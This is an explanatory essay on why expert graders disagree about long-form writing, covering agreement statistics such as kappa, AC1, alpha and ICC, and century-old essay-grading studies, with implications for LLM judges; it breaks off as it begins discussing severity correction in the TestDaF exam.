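# Why expert graders disagree about long-form writing, and what that means for scoring machine-written text

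## What it means for two graders to agree

Grading means reading a text against some standard and giving it a score. Examination boards grade essays, funding agencies grade proposals, and the companies that build large language models (the programs behind chatbots) grade the long answers and reports those models write. Unlike a multiple-choice test, long-form writing has no answer key, so its score depends partly on who grades it. Researchers have spent more than a century measuring how much. They call the person who scores a rater, marker, reader or judge. Here, "grader" means any of these, or a language model doing the same job (an "LLM judge"). Most graders work from a rubric, a set of written scoring instructions. A holistic rubric yields one overall score, while an analytic rubric yields a score for each quality, such as evidence or organisation.

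Suppose two engineers grade a thirty-page report on a city's flood defences using the same rubric, which runs from 1 to 10. Grader A gives it a 7 and grader B a 6. We can't learn much from that gap alone. B may give every report one point less than A does. B may have caught an error in the cost estimates that A missed, or may have read the report late on a Friday and would give it a 7 on Monday. Or the two may want different things from a flood report. Distinguishing these explanations takes more reports, usually more graders, and some care about what "agree" means.

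### Agreement, reliability and validity

Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, separated two ideas that people still run together. Agreement is how often, or how closely, graders give the same text the same score. Reliability is about the differences between texts: how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences that other graders would also find. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, write reliability as a fraction:

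reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Variance measures spread and is roughly the average squared distance from the mean. In one toy example, measurements of spinal movement in six patients have a true variance of 9.6 and an error variance of 12.8. More than half of the variation is therefore measurement error, and reliability, the true variance divided by the total, is 9.6 / 22.4 = 0.43.

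Tinsley and Weiss made up three tables of scores to show how agreement and reliability can differ. In each, three judges rate ten counsellors for empathy on a nine-point scale. In the first table, the judges give identical scores. In the second, judge 2 always scores two points above judge 1, and judge 3 two points above judge 2. No two judges ever give a counsellor the same score, but all three rank the counsellors in the same order, so reliability (in the sense of relative standing) is perfect even though there is no agreement. In the third table, every score lies between 3 and 5. The judges are within a point of one another on seven of the ten counsellors, but a counsellor whom one judge ranks near the top may well rank near the bottom for another, so agreement is high and there is almost no reliability. Either the counsellors really are alike or the judges used the scale badly, and Tinsley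 and Weiss suggest finding out which by having the judges rate some counsellors who are known to differ.

Validity is whether the scores measure the quality they are meant to measure. Two graders who score essays by length could agree perfectly and rank the essays reliably without measuring the quality of the argument. *The Miscalculation of Interrater Reliability* (Szafran, 2017) treats reliability as a necessary condition for validity, since scores that are mostly noise can't track anything. But if twenty graders' scores scatter widely around the right one, their average can still land close to it, because independent errors cancel. The average is then fairly valid, even though no single score deserves much trust.

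Efforts to raise agreement can also change what graders measure. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020), an article from the US assessment centre NCIEA, describes a rubric that reserved a score of 3 for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. The revision replaced this with the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this type raised agreement by up to 30%. The article reports no loss of validity, but graders using the new wording no longer have to decide whether an explanation is thorough, which might be what one most wants to know about a long report.

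### Percent agreement and correlation

Suppose the two engineers go on to score four more flood reports.

| Report | Grader A | Grader B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 |

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of texts that get the same score from both graders. Here it is 0%. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, is a perfect 1.0 because its formula subtracts each grader's own mean. A's mean is 5 and B's is 4, so both sets of scores become −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, which removes B's severity (a consistent tendency to score lower than others). The formula also divides by each grader's own spread, so the correlation would still be 1.0 if B had used a narrower range and scored the five reports 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6.

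Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, argues that treating interrater reliability as a single concept is imprecise at best. He sorts the statistics into three families. Consensus estimates, such as percent agreement, measure whether graders give the same scores. Consistency estimates, such as correlation, measure only whether each grader applies some standard consistently. Measurement estimates come from statistical models that use every score, including discrepant ones, and also estimate each grader's severity. One such model is the many-facet Rasch model, which is common in language testing.

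High consensus doesn't guarantee high consistency, or the reverse. In one of Stemler's examples, two judges score 80 people as 0 or 1 and match on 96% of them, but nearly everyone gets a 0 and the correlation is only 0.39. In another, two judges score 60 people from 0 to 4 with a correlation of 0.80 but match on only 47%.

B's missing point doesn't matter if both engineers score every report and the only question is which report is best. If the engineers split the reports between them, those B grades lose a point, and the average of all the scores depends on both the quality of the reports and who happened to grade them.

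Testing programmes often relax percent agreement by counting scores within one point as a match. On that measure, A and B agree 100% of the time. Stemler points out that on a four-point scale almost any two scores are within a point, so agreement below 90% would be surprising.

### Cohen's kappa and the base-rate problem

A worse defect of percent agreement is that graders can match without paying attention. Lecturers at the University of York give the example of two observers whose judgements are unrelated. If each says "yes" to 10 cases in 100 and "no" to the rest, they agree on 82 cases out of 100 by chance.

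Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, corrects for this. Work out how often the graders would match if each handed out passes at their usual rate without regard to the text, and call that chance agreement. The most that two graders can achieve beyond chance is 1 minus chance agreement. Kappa is the share of that room they actually fill:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

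It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when graders match no more often than chance, and negative when they match less.

Now let two graders mark 100 answers pass or fail. Each passes 90, and they agree on 84.

| | B passes | B fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A passes | 82 | 8 |
| A fails | 8 | 2 |

If two graders each pass 90 of 100 answers and agree on 84, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 for two passes plus 0.1 × 0.1 for two fails, or 0.82. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. If each grader passes 50 answers instead and they still agree on 84, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68. Kappa differs between the two cases only because the base rate, the share of answers that pass, changed while percent agreement stayed the same.

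It's tempting to conclude that the second pair are better graders. They needn't be. The University of York's *Cohen's Kappa*, a set of lecture notes on measurement in medicine, derives what happens when two observers are each right with probability q, independently and whatever the true answer is (the notes call this a very strong assumption). If p is the share of cases that truly belong in the first category, then

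kappa = (2q − 1)² p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q) + (2q − 1)² p(1 − p)]

With q = 0.912, two such graders agree on 84% of answers at any base rate. On a pile where half the answers deserve to pass, their kappa is 0.68. On a pile where 98.5% deserve to pass, each grader passes about 90% and their kappa is 0.11. So the two tables above could come from the same people. Kappa depends on both the graders and the pile of texts, so it is a mistake to compare it across piles with different pass rates, as Stemler also warns.

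The low figure has some merit, though. In the first table, B failed only two of the ten answers that A failed, and we would expect one by chance. The two graders are almost no use for finding weak answers, which the 84% agreement doesn't show.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, takes the opposite view and proposes a replacement for kappa called AC1. It has the same form as kappa but defines chance agreement differently. In Gwet's model, graders know where most texts belong and guess only on the ones they're unsure of. When at least one of two graders guesses, they agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the share of texts on which somebody guessed. That share can't be observed, so Gwet estimates it from the average pass rate p as 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when graders pass half the texts and falls towards 0 when they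 pass nearly all. Chance agreement is then 2p(1 − p).

For the 90% pile, AC1's estimate of chance agreement is 0.18, so AC1 is (0.84 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.80. For the 50% pile, the estimate is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.68, the same as kappa. In a more extreme example from Gwet, two raters classify 125 people, both put the same 118 in the "+" category, and agree on 94% overall. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03, while AC1 is 0.94.

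But for the two York observers whose judgements are unrelated, kappa correctly gives 0, while AC1 gives (0.82 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.78. AC1's estimate of guessing also seems unreliable at the other end, since the formula treats a pile that really is half good and half bad as if everybody had guessed. The choice between the coefficients depends on whether a grader who wasn't really judging would pass things at the customary rate or toss a coin. I don't think the scores can settle that, so it is sensible to print the two-by-two table next to whichever coefficient one prefers.

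Kappa can be low when scores bunch together, even if raters nearly always agree, and recent papers often run into this problem. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), a review of AI models for geographic data, two raters matched on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another. The paper lists kappa as 0.00 both times, though in the second case the formula gives zero divided by zero. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, the same two annotators had a linearly weighted kappa of 0.91 on a count that spread across its range, but low kappas on rating scales where the scores bunched together. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw percent agreement alongside chance-corrected figures for this reason.

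### Ordered scales, many graders and missing scores

Plain kappa treats every mismatch alike, so on a ten-point scale a 6 against a 7 counts as much as a 1 against a 10, which makes little sense. For the five flood reports, plain kappa is −0.19, worse than chance, although A's and B's scores never differ by more than a point.

Weighted kappa charges a penalty for each mismatch according to its size. With linear weights the penalty is the number of points between the two scores, and with quadratic weights it is that number squared, so a two-point gap costs four times as much as a one-point gap. Then

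weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

In the flood example, every pair of scores differs by one point, so the average observed penalty is 1. The penalty expected by chance is the average squared gap over all 25 pairings of A's five scores with B's five, which is 5. Quadratic weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.

The choice of weights can change kappa a great deal. In an example from the University of York notes, a family doctor and a health visitor each rated the physical health of 366 people as poor, fair, good or excellent. Kappa for these ratings is 0.13 without weights, 0.23 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights. Cohen wanted a committee of experts to choose the weights in advance, but according to the notes, most people probably use their software's default.

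Kappa in its basic form also needs exactly two graders who have both scored everything. Real grading projects rarely look like that, and Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out a coefficient that copes with any number of graders and with gaps in the data:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed part measures the difference within every pair of scores given to the same text. A text with four scores has more pairs than a text with two, so each pair is weighted to make every score count once. The expected part measures the differences between pairs drawn from a pool of all the scores. A text with only one score has no pairs and is left out.

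Krippendorff's worked example has four observers scoring twelve items from 1 to 5, with 7 of the 48 possible scores missing. Alpha depends on how the analyst interprets those scores. It is 0.743 if they are only names for categories, 0.815 if they are ranks, and 0.849 if the steps between them are equal. Because alpha pools all the graders, it counts differences in severity as disagreement, so the flood reports get 0.80 with equal steps. Alpha also has the base-rate problem, since it is 0.12 for the pass/fail table with 90 passes from each grader, almost the same as kappa.

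### Two forms of the intraclass correlation

For numerical scores the standard statistic is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which estimates the reliability fraction directly. It splits the variation in scores into a part due to texts, a part due to graders' severity, and a remainder. The split allows two definitions:

consistency ICC = text variance / (text variance + remainder)

absolute-agreement ICC = text variance / (text variance + severity variance + remainder)

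For the flood reports, the text variance is 2.5, the severity variance is 0.5 and the remainder is zero. Consistency is therefore 1.0 and absolute agreement is 2.5 / 3.0 = 0.83. The following figures all come from one small table of scores.

| Statistic | Value for the five flood reports |
| --- | --- |
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.19 |
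| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, equal steps | 0.80 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.83 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |

The gap between the two ICC forms can be much wider. For the judges whose scores always differ by two points, Tinsley and Weiss calculate 1.00 if severity doesn't count as error and 0.18 if it does. The 0.18 comes from a model that doesn't include which judge gave which score. The absolute-agreement formula above, which includes that information, gives 0.36. Koo and Li count ten forms of the ICC and ask authors to report which one they used, with a confidence interval.

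The ICC has its own version of the base-rate problem, because it depends on how much the texts vary in quality. Suppose graders' errors, including differences in severity, have a variance of 1. On essays from a whole national cohort, with a text variance of 4, the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.80. On essays from one selective school, with a text variance of 1, the same graders with the same error variance get 0.50. A low ICC may therefore mean that the graders were careless or that the texts were all about equally good. Reports from several leading language models could easily be about equally good.

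Szafran's study shows that a published ICC can greatly overstate how well graders agree if outlying scores are dropped before it is calculated. A US university, which he calls Grand Plains, sampled 113 student papers and had two trained faculty members score each paper on five dimensions of writing, from 0 to 4. If the two differed by more than a point, a third person scored the paper and the university dropped the outlying score. It then reported ICCs between 0.56 and 0.75. Szafran calculated ICCs from the original pairs of scores and got values between 0.09 and 0.47. He also put random numbers through the university's procedure ten times, and the resulting ICCs averaged 0.64, compared with 0.67 for the real graders.

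A second panel at the same university scored a different set of 132 papers with the same rubric and similar training. Its ICCs on the five dimensions, calculated properly, averaged 0.75, compared with 0.31 for the first panel. Szafran found no significant differences in age, test scores or grades between the two groups of students. His best guess is that the second panel happened to include two forceful talkers, whose explanations of their practice scores started a useful argument about the criteria, but he says he can't test this after the fact. Whatever the cause, reliability was a property of each set of scores rather than of the rubric.

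### What the verbal labels rest on

Papers often translate these numbers into words. The usual source is a 1977 article by Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who called kappa values up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They did not base the boundaries on data, and *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they acknowledged the bands were arbitrary but still recommended them as a guide. Koo and Li's bands for the ICC are stricter: below 0.5 is "poor", 0.5 to 0.75 "moderate" and 0.75 to 0.9 "good". A coefficient of 0.45 is therefore moderate on Landis and Koch's scale but poor on Koo and Li's. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* says the Landis and Koch labels are inappropriate for AC1, whose values aren't comparable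 to kappa's.

The other popular rule is a minimum of 0.70. Stemler reports it for consistency coefficients and, as 70%, for plain agreement. The unrelated York observers agreed 82% of the time, well above the 70% minimum for plain agreement. Szafran cites authors who would accept 0.50 or even 0.40 for some purposes, and remarks that psychometric theory does not define an acceptable level.

A single cut-off for acceptable agreement is unlikely to work, because how much an error matters depends on how the scores are used. A board deciding whether a candidate may practise medicine needs each individual score to be right, undistorted by the grader's severity. A team comparing the average quality of two language models over several hundred reports can tolerate much noisier scores, provided the same graders score both models, because each grader's severity then affects both equally. The team should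 worry more about disagreement that favours one model's style, which could go unnoticed even when the agreement coefficient looks respectable.

### Where disagreement comes from

According to NCIEA, agreement statistics cannot establish how much error graders make or what type it is. Finding that out requires knowing the possible sources of error and collecting scores in a way that separates them.

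Severity is the easiest to find, because it shifts all of a grader's scores in one direction. If several graders score the same texts, comparing their averages will show it, and a statistical correction can remove most of it. Drift is a change in a grader's standard over time. Two graders who drift together will still agree with each other, so detecting it requires an outside check, either by mixing in texts that have settled expert scores or by having new graders rescore old texts. Stemler suggests that even trained pairs who divide up the work should both score about 30% of the texts, to catch one of them drifting from the other.

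In the halo effect, a grader's overall impression pulls separate criterion scores together. A grader who likes a report's prose, for example, also gives it a high mark for evidence. Scores on an analytic rubric with ten criteria may then contain fewer than ten separate pieces of information, and two graders may agree closely on all ten only because both liked the prose.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein named much of the rest in their 2021 book *Noise*. They call differences in severity level noise. Pattern noise is what remains after removing each grader's general severity. For example, A may be harsher than B on reports with weak statistics but more lenient on reports with clumsy writing. The variances of the two add, so if level noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 points and pattern noise 0.8, total noise is the square root of 0.36 + 0.64, or 1.0. Correcting every grader's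 severity perfectly would only reduce that to 0.8.

Some of what looks like pattern noise is occasion noise, the difference between one grader's scores for the same text at different times. Separating the two requires graders to score the same text more than once. This is difficult with people because, as Tinsley and Weiss point out, they may remember their first score. It is easier with language models. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran LLM judges three times on the same items and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure each judge's agreement with itself. However, graders can each be perfectly consistent and still disagree with one another about every text.

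The last source of disagreement is differing values. Graders may read carefully and apply the rubric consistently but still want different things from the writing. More training may remove this disagreement from the scores, but Stemler, citing the measurement specialist John Linacre, warns that training judges into a forced consensus can make them less independent and threaten the validity of the result.

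When graders interpret a criterion differently, one can seem more severe than the other. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) had two LLM judges mark AI-written answers to clinical questions, one criterion at a time. They agreed on 90% of 1,772 decisions, with a kappa of 0.79 and an AC1 of 0.80, and the second judge was stricter. Much of the gap came from one criterion, a penalty for citing an irrelevant source, which the second judge applied to 43% of the answers and the first to 1%. Agreement rose to 93% when that criterion was excluded. When it was included, some of the AI systems' rankings depended on which judge did the marking. Gumus leaves physicians to decide whether a source that is relevant but indirect deserves the penalty.

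## The same student essays graded by many readers, 1912 to 2011

In 1912 Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott published the marks that 142 English teachers, each at a different American high school, had given to the same two examination papers by first-year pupils. The teachers used the ordinary percentage scale and had no rubric. According to Starch's later account in his textbook *Educational Psychology* (1919), paper A received marks from 64 to 98 and paper B from 50 to 98. Schools at the time set the passing mark at 70 or 75. The pupil's own teacher had passed paper B, but 22 of the other teachers failed it.

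A range depends only on the highest and lowest marks, and it tends to widen as more graders take part, so these figures overstate the typical disagreement. The middle half of the marks for paper B lay between 75 and 85. Even that is the difference between a bare pass and a comfortable one, and half the teachers gave marks outside that interval.

Starch and Elliott repeated the exercise in two other subjects, since marking English might be a matter of taste. More than 110 mathematics teachers graded a geometry paper, giving it marks from 28 to 92, and 70 history teachers graded a history paper, giving it marks from 43 to 90.

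### Starch's attempt to find the causes

Starch then tried to work out how much each possible cause contributed to the disagreement. He had ten instructors in one department, freshman English at the University of Wisconsin, mark the same ten papers. Their marks differed from each paper's mean by an average of 5.3 points. The average difference was 5.4 points in the 1912 study, which used teachers from 142 schools, so differences between schools explained almost none of the disagreement.

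Next he adjusted for differences in severity by shifting each instructor's marks until all ten instructors had the same average. The harshest had averaged 13 points below the group and the most lenient 6 points above it. The typical distance fell from 5.3 to 4.3. Finally he had teachers mark their own papers again without seeing their first marks. Their second marks differed from their first by 2.2 points, or 1.75 after he allowed for a general shift in each teacher's standard between rounds. He attributed the remaining disagreement to teachers giving different credit or penalties for the same thing.

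| Source of disagreement | Starch's estimate, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Standards of different schools | 0.10 |
| Severity of individual teachers | 1.00 |
| Different credit or penalty for the same feature | 2.55 |
| Inconsistency when re-marking | 1.75 |
| Total | 5.40 |

The last three rows are close to what Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein called level, pattern and occasion noise a century later. Starch's arithmetic is flawed because he subtracted average distances from one another, and average distances don't add up the way variances do. An analysis of variance on the 100 marks he printed gives a variance of 27 for severity and 43 for everything else that made instructors disagree. Severity therefore accounts for 39% of the disagreement, not the roughly one-fifth his table implies. Much of the variance in severity comes from one very harsh instructor.

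For the same marks, reliability depends heavily on which papers are included. The absolute-agreement ICC for a single instructor is 0.63 across all ten papers, but 0.45 without one paper that was far worse than the rest. All ten instructors ranked that paper last, giving it marks from 20 to 68.

As a remedy, Starch proposed five letter grades in place of the percentage scale, because two papers had to be about seven points apart before three-quarters of teachers would prefer the better one. He also wanted teachers with large classes to give out the five grades in roughly fixed proportions of 7%, 24%, 38%, 24% and 7%, from highest to lowest. Fixed proportions would correct for some teachers grading more harshly than others, but not for teachers ranking the same papers differently. Starch conceded that a coarser scale leaves the amount of disagreement much the same.

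### Ninety teachers trained on the same traits

If teachers disagree because they weigh faults differently, the obvious thing to try is a common list of what to look for. Hunter Brimi, a high-school English teacher in Knoxville, Tennessee, saw one district do this and described it in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (2011). Ninety teachers from 12 schools spent two summer days learning "6+1 Traits", a scheme that divides writing into ideas, organisation, voice, word choice, sentence fluency, conventions (mainly grammar and spelling) and presentation. They had a few more hours of training during the school year.

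In spring 2008 each teacher received the same research essay, an argument against abortion by one of Brimi's former pupils. Brimi had given it 83. He asked the teachers to build a 100-point rubric from the traits, score the essay with it and not consult one another. Seventy-three returned a usable score. The scores ran from 50 to 96, with a mean of 81.2 and a standard deviation of 9.6. On the state's grading scale, 10 teachers gave the essay an A, 18 a B, 30 a C, 9 a D and 6 an F.

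Brimi concluded that the trained teachers disagreed as much as those of 1912. The ranges are similar, with 46 points in 2011 and 34 and 48 in 1912 by Starch's account (Brimi gives 37 and 44). But Brimi's study had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the two days of training reduced disagreement.

The teachers also followed the training unevenly. One refused to take part, and 13 of the 86 whose papers Brimi kept did not score out of 100 as he had asked. Some wrote down a grade with hardly a mark, while others numbered the grammar errors according to an older handbook. Even those who built a rubric had to decide for themselves how many points each trait was worth. One teacher rated several traits 4 out of 6, which the scheme calls "effective", and converted this to 9 points out of 14, or 64%, a failing grade in that district. The teachers shared the names of the traits but had no common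 standard for converting a judgement about a trait into points.

Some of the disagreement was about writing. Several teachers took off points because the thesis came late in the essay, though Brimi thinks a late thesis is a sound tactic on a divisive subject. Others objected to the word "you" in the opening scene, and one failed the paper mainly for that. Brimi admits that opinions about abortion may also have widened the spread of grades. Because the teachers graded only one essay, it is impossible to tell how much of the spread came from harsh teachers and how much from teachers who disliked this particular essay.

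### Fifty-three readers and no instructions

Paul Diederich, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service (ETS) in the United States, had run a much larger study half a century earlier. He and his colleagues wanted to see how educated people judge writing when nobody tells them what to value, hoping that knowing why readers disagree would help to reduce the disagreement. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961) used 53 readers from six fields: college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The readers each sorted 300 papers by college freshmen into nine grades by their own standards.

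Of the 300 papers, 94% received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and none received fewer than five. The median correlation between pairs of readers was 0.31.

The number of different grades an essay receives depends partly on the number of readers. With 53 people sorting, a handful of eccentric judgements is enough to fill most of the nine grades. The correlation between readers' grades doesn't depend on the number of readers in this way. If each reader's grades combine a merit that all readers perceive with something particular to that reader, a correlation of 0.31 means that about 31% of the variation in one reader's grades reflects the shared part.

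The 0.31 can be roughly compared with results from the College Board's English Composition Test, a college admissions test whose readers worked under direction. ETS's report *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (1964) puts the reliability of a single reading at 0.41, and of two readings added together at 0.577, for more than 80,000 papers. One reading of one essay is a weak measurement at either 0.31 or 0.41, and because the papers and readers were different, the gap between those figures can't be attributed to direction alone.

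Averaging helps a great deal. If readers' errors are independent, the Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, gives the reliability of an average of k readers from the correlation r between two of them:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.31 between readers, the average of two readers' grades has a reliability of 0.47. That rises to 0.69 with five readers, 0.80 with nine and 0.96 with all 53. Another panel of 53 people from the same six fields would put the papers in almost the same order, even though any two of its members would often disagree.

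### Factor analysis of readers

A correlation of 0.31 could arise because every reader is a noisy judge of the same quality, or because groups of readers want different things. Factor analysis can help distinguish these explanations. Psychologists normally use it to find out whether a few underlying abilities would explain how scores on many tests correlate across many people. Diederich and his colleagues instead treated the readers as the tests and the papers as the people.

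The analysis starts with a table of 300 rows, one for each paper, and 53 columns, one for each reader. Correlating every column with every other gives 1,378 correlations. Severity drops out at this point, as it does from any correlation. The analyst then looks for a small number of factors. A factor is a hypothetical ranking of the papers, and each reader has a "loading" on it, which is how strongly that reader's grades follow the ranking. When the factors are independent of one another, the loadings of two readers predict the correlation between them:

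predicted correlation = sum, over all factors, of (reader P's loading × reader Q's loading)

Suppose that readers P, Q and R all have a loading of 0.5 on a factor for general merit, which predicts a correlation of 0.25 for each pair. If P and Q each correlate with R at 0.25 but with each other at 0.41, then general merit leaves 0.16 of the correlation between P and Q unexplained. A second factor, on which P and Q each have a loading of 0.4 and R has a loading of zero, accounts for the difference. It represents a taste that P and Q share and R doesn't. In a real analysis, the evidence for such a factor comes from a cluster of readers rather than one pair.

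Squaring a reader's loadings gives the share of the variation in that reader's grades that each factor accounts for. For P, 25% of the variation follows general merit, 16% follows the taste shared with Q, and the remaining 59% is not shared with any other reader.

An unexplained 0.16 might also be due to chance. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had tried the method at ETS on 20 readers and 38 essays. They found a large general factor, indicating considerable agreement, and three weak group factors that might have reflected schools of thought or just chance. With 38 essays, a correlation of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.15, so gaps of 0.16 are common. With 300 papers the standard error is about 0.05, so the larger study could distinguish shared taste from chance much more reliably.

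The factor analysis found five schools of readers, which *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014) lists as ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavour. Readers in the ideas school cared most about what the writer had to say. The mechanics school reacted to errors in grammar, punctuation and spelling, the organisation school to the order of the argument, and the wording school to the choice of words. "Flavour" was roughly the personality of the writing. Factor analysis doesn't name the schools, so an analyst has to look at what the readers with the highest loadings have in common. Here the readers' written comments on the papers helped.

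If a paper has an original argument and a spelling mistake in every other line, a reader from the ideas school may put it in the seventh grade and a reader from the mechanics school in the third. Each might well give it the same grade again a month later. Belonging to a school is a matter of degree, however, since one reader can have loadings on several factors.

The schools did not correspond neatly to professions. Diederich and colleagues report that readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. If lawyers had a standard of their own, they would probably agree best with other lawyers. It seems more likely that the English teachers were closer to the common opinion than the other readers were, or graded more consistently.

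More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or the preferences of single readers, not from any school of readers. A factor appears only when several readers depart from the general opinion in the same direction. If only one reader marks down every paper that uses "you", the analysis can't distinguish that consistent standard from carelessness. Separating them requires the same readers to grade the same papers again, as in Starch's experiment. There, teachers' inconsistency with themselves was smaller than their differences over what to reward, but not much smaller.

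### Error to reduce, or legitimate difference

Most measurement specialists have regarded all of this disagreement as error, including the differences between schools of readers. A student has one essay and doesn't choose who reads it. If the grade depends on whether an ideas reader or a mechanics reader happens to pick it up, part of the grade is due to chance, however sincerely each reader holds their own standard.

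Examiners have used two broad remedies for disagreement between readers, which *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (Haswell and Elliot, 2019) calls pooled-rater and adjusted-rater scoring. Pooled-rater scoring averages the scores of several independent readers without trying to make them agree. Examiners in Devon, England, used it from 1940 for children seeking places at secondary school. Four teachers read each essay quickly and scored it on a 13-point scale, and the examiners averaged the four scores. Adjusted-rater scoring, which spread in the United States through the College Board, tries to make readers score more alike. It uses scoring guides, anchor essays and training, as California's Golden State Examination later did, and adds another reading when two scores are too far apart.

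Pooling averages the scores of readers from the five schools, so a paper with good ideas and bad spelling gets credit from some readers and not from others. With training, the readers agree beforehand on how much weight to give each quality. Training requires fewer readers, which matters when there are 80,000 papers, but somebody has to decide what those weights are.

In a 1994 article titled "Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?", the education researcher Pamela Moss questioned the aim of getting scorers to agree. Her model was closer to a hiring committee than to an exam. Committee members read a candidate's whole file, know the setting, and argue out their disagreements, and the process isn't considered worthless because their first impressions differed. On this interpretive view, disagreement between informed readers is a reason to look at the work again. Requiring independent scores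 to match discourages the kinds of task and reading that bring out such differences.

The most detailed evidence for this side concerns how many things teachers consider when they grade. Broad (2003), in *Textual Criteria*, a chapter of the book *What We Really Value*, studied a first-year English programme that he calls City University. Its teachers met to agree on standards and then, in groups of three, to pass or fail student work. In 27 transcripts of those meetings and of interviews, he counted 89 kinds of criteria that the teachers used to defend their decisions, compared with five or six categories in a typical scoring guide. Of the 46 that concerned the text, the teachers discussed mechanics most, but they also talked at length about whether a piece had "significance", meaning signs that the writer had learned something by writing it. They disliked significance tacked on at the end.

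Another 22 criteria concerned the context, such as whether failing would be good for the student. Broad notes that the same text might pass or fail depending on which of these criteria a reader brought up. Teachers also judged how well students had revised their work, although they saw no drafts and administrators had told them to judge only the text.

Broad argues that a rubric with five categories hides most of this. He criticized Diederich's study as an attempt "to simplify and standardize" the evaluation of writing, and others agreed. Haswell once made a similar criticism but later thought it unfair. Diederich despised school marks and wanted to replace them with folders of evidence about each pupil, and in the early 1950s he drafted a 97-item profile for this purpose. The eight-criterion scale he derived from the 1961 factors became popular for producing total scores, but according to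 Haswell, he meant it as a common vocabulary to help teachers find out why they disagreed about a paper.

The five factors and the 89 criteria are largely compatible findings. Factor analysis detects a taste only when some readers share it and others don't. If all 53 readers had cared equally about whether a paper kept to its subject, that would have shown up in their general agreement, not as a separate group of readers. Broad counted reasons that people gave in conversation, and many of his 89 overlap. The reason someone gives aloud may not be the one that decided the grade, and Broad warns that time spent on a criterion doesn't equal its importance.

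The charge that forced agreement narrows what graders value has better support. Brimi describes earlier research by Elizabeth Kahn on 15 English teachers at one school who wrote a common rubric and swapped papers to keep the marking fair. Kahn found that the rubric mostly rewarded a rigid five-paragraph form and paid less attention to whether the essay was persuasive. Something similar may explain why teachers in Brimi's study penalised the late thesis, since their state's writing test discouraged it. Graders can check for a thesis in the first paragraph with very little disagreement. Replacing "thorough" with a count of details, as in the NCIEA example, also raises agreement by giving graders something easy to check.

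From the measurement side, Mislevy (1994), in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?*, gives Moss a good reply on one point. If reliability means a particular coefficient, such as the correlation between two raters, a judgement can be valid without it, because that coefficient doesn't suit every problem. If reliability means that the evidence is credible enough to support the conclusion, a judgement can't be valid without it. Someone who accepts unrepresentative or mistaken observations may reach the right answer, but only by coincidence. A hiring committee that reaches its decision by discussion still owes the candidate some reason to think that another competent committee, with the same file, would not have decided on a whim.

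Expert readers can also agree without a rubric. William Smith studied how the University of Pittsburgh placed new students in writing courses, and found that teachers agreed more about a placement when they had recently taught the course in question. *Coming to Terms* (Lynne, 2004) recounts that Pittsburgh then changed its procedure so that only those teachers decided who should enter a course. They knew what happened to students placed in the wrong class, and could ask a narrower question than how good the essay was. This supports Moss's belief in readers who know the context, and it also produced the consistency that measurement specialists ask for.

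Neither side can tell from a single low grade whether it reflects error or legitimate difference. The 1961 figures suggest that both are common. Expert judgement can be defended when readers belong to one of the five schools, or when a lone reader would stand by their grade on a second reading, but not when a teacher gives the same paper a different mark a few weeks later. Ofqual, England's examinations regulator, has since accepted that an essay can have more than one legitimate mark, but that doesn't settle how far apart two legitimate marks may be.

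## Severe and lenient examiners in the TestDaF language exam

Severity is the only source of disagreement that examiners can correct with arithmetic, if they can estimate it. The Test of German as a Foreign Language (TestDaF), which foreign applicants to German universities can take in their home countries, makes this correction. In the writing section, examinees have an hour to describe a chart or table and then argue a position on the same topic. A central institute in Germany grades all the essays.

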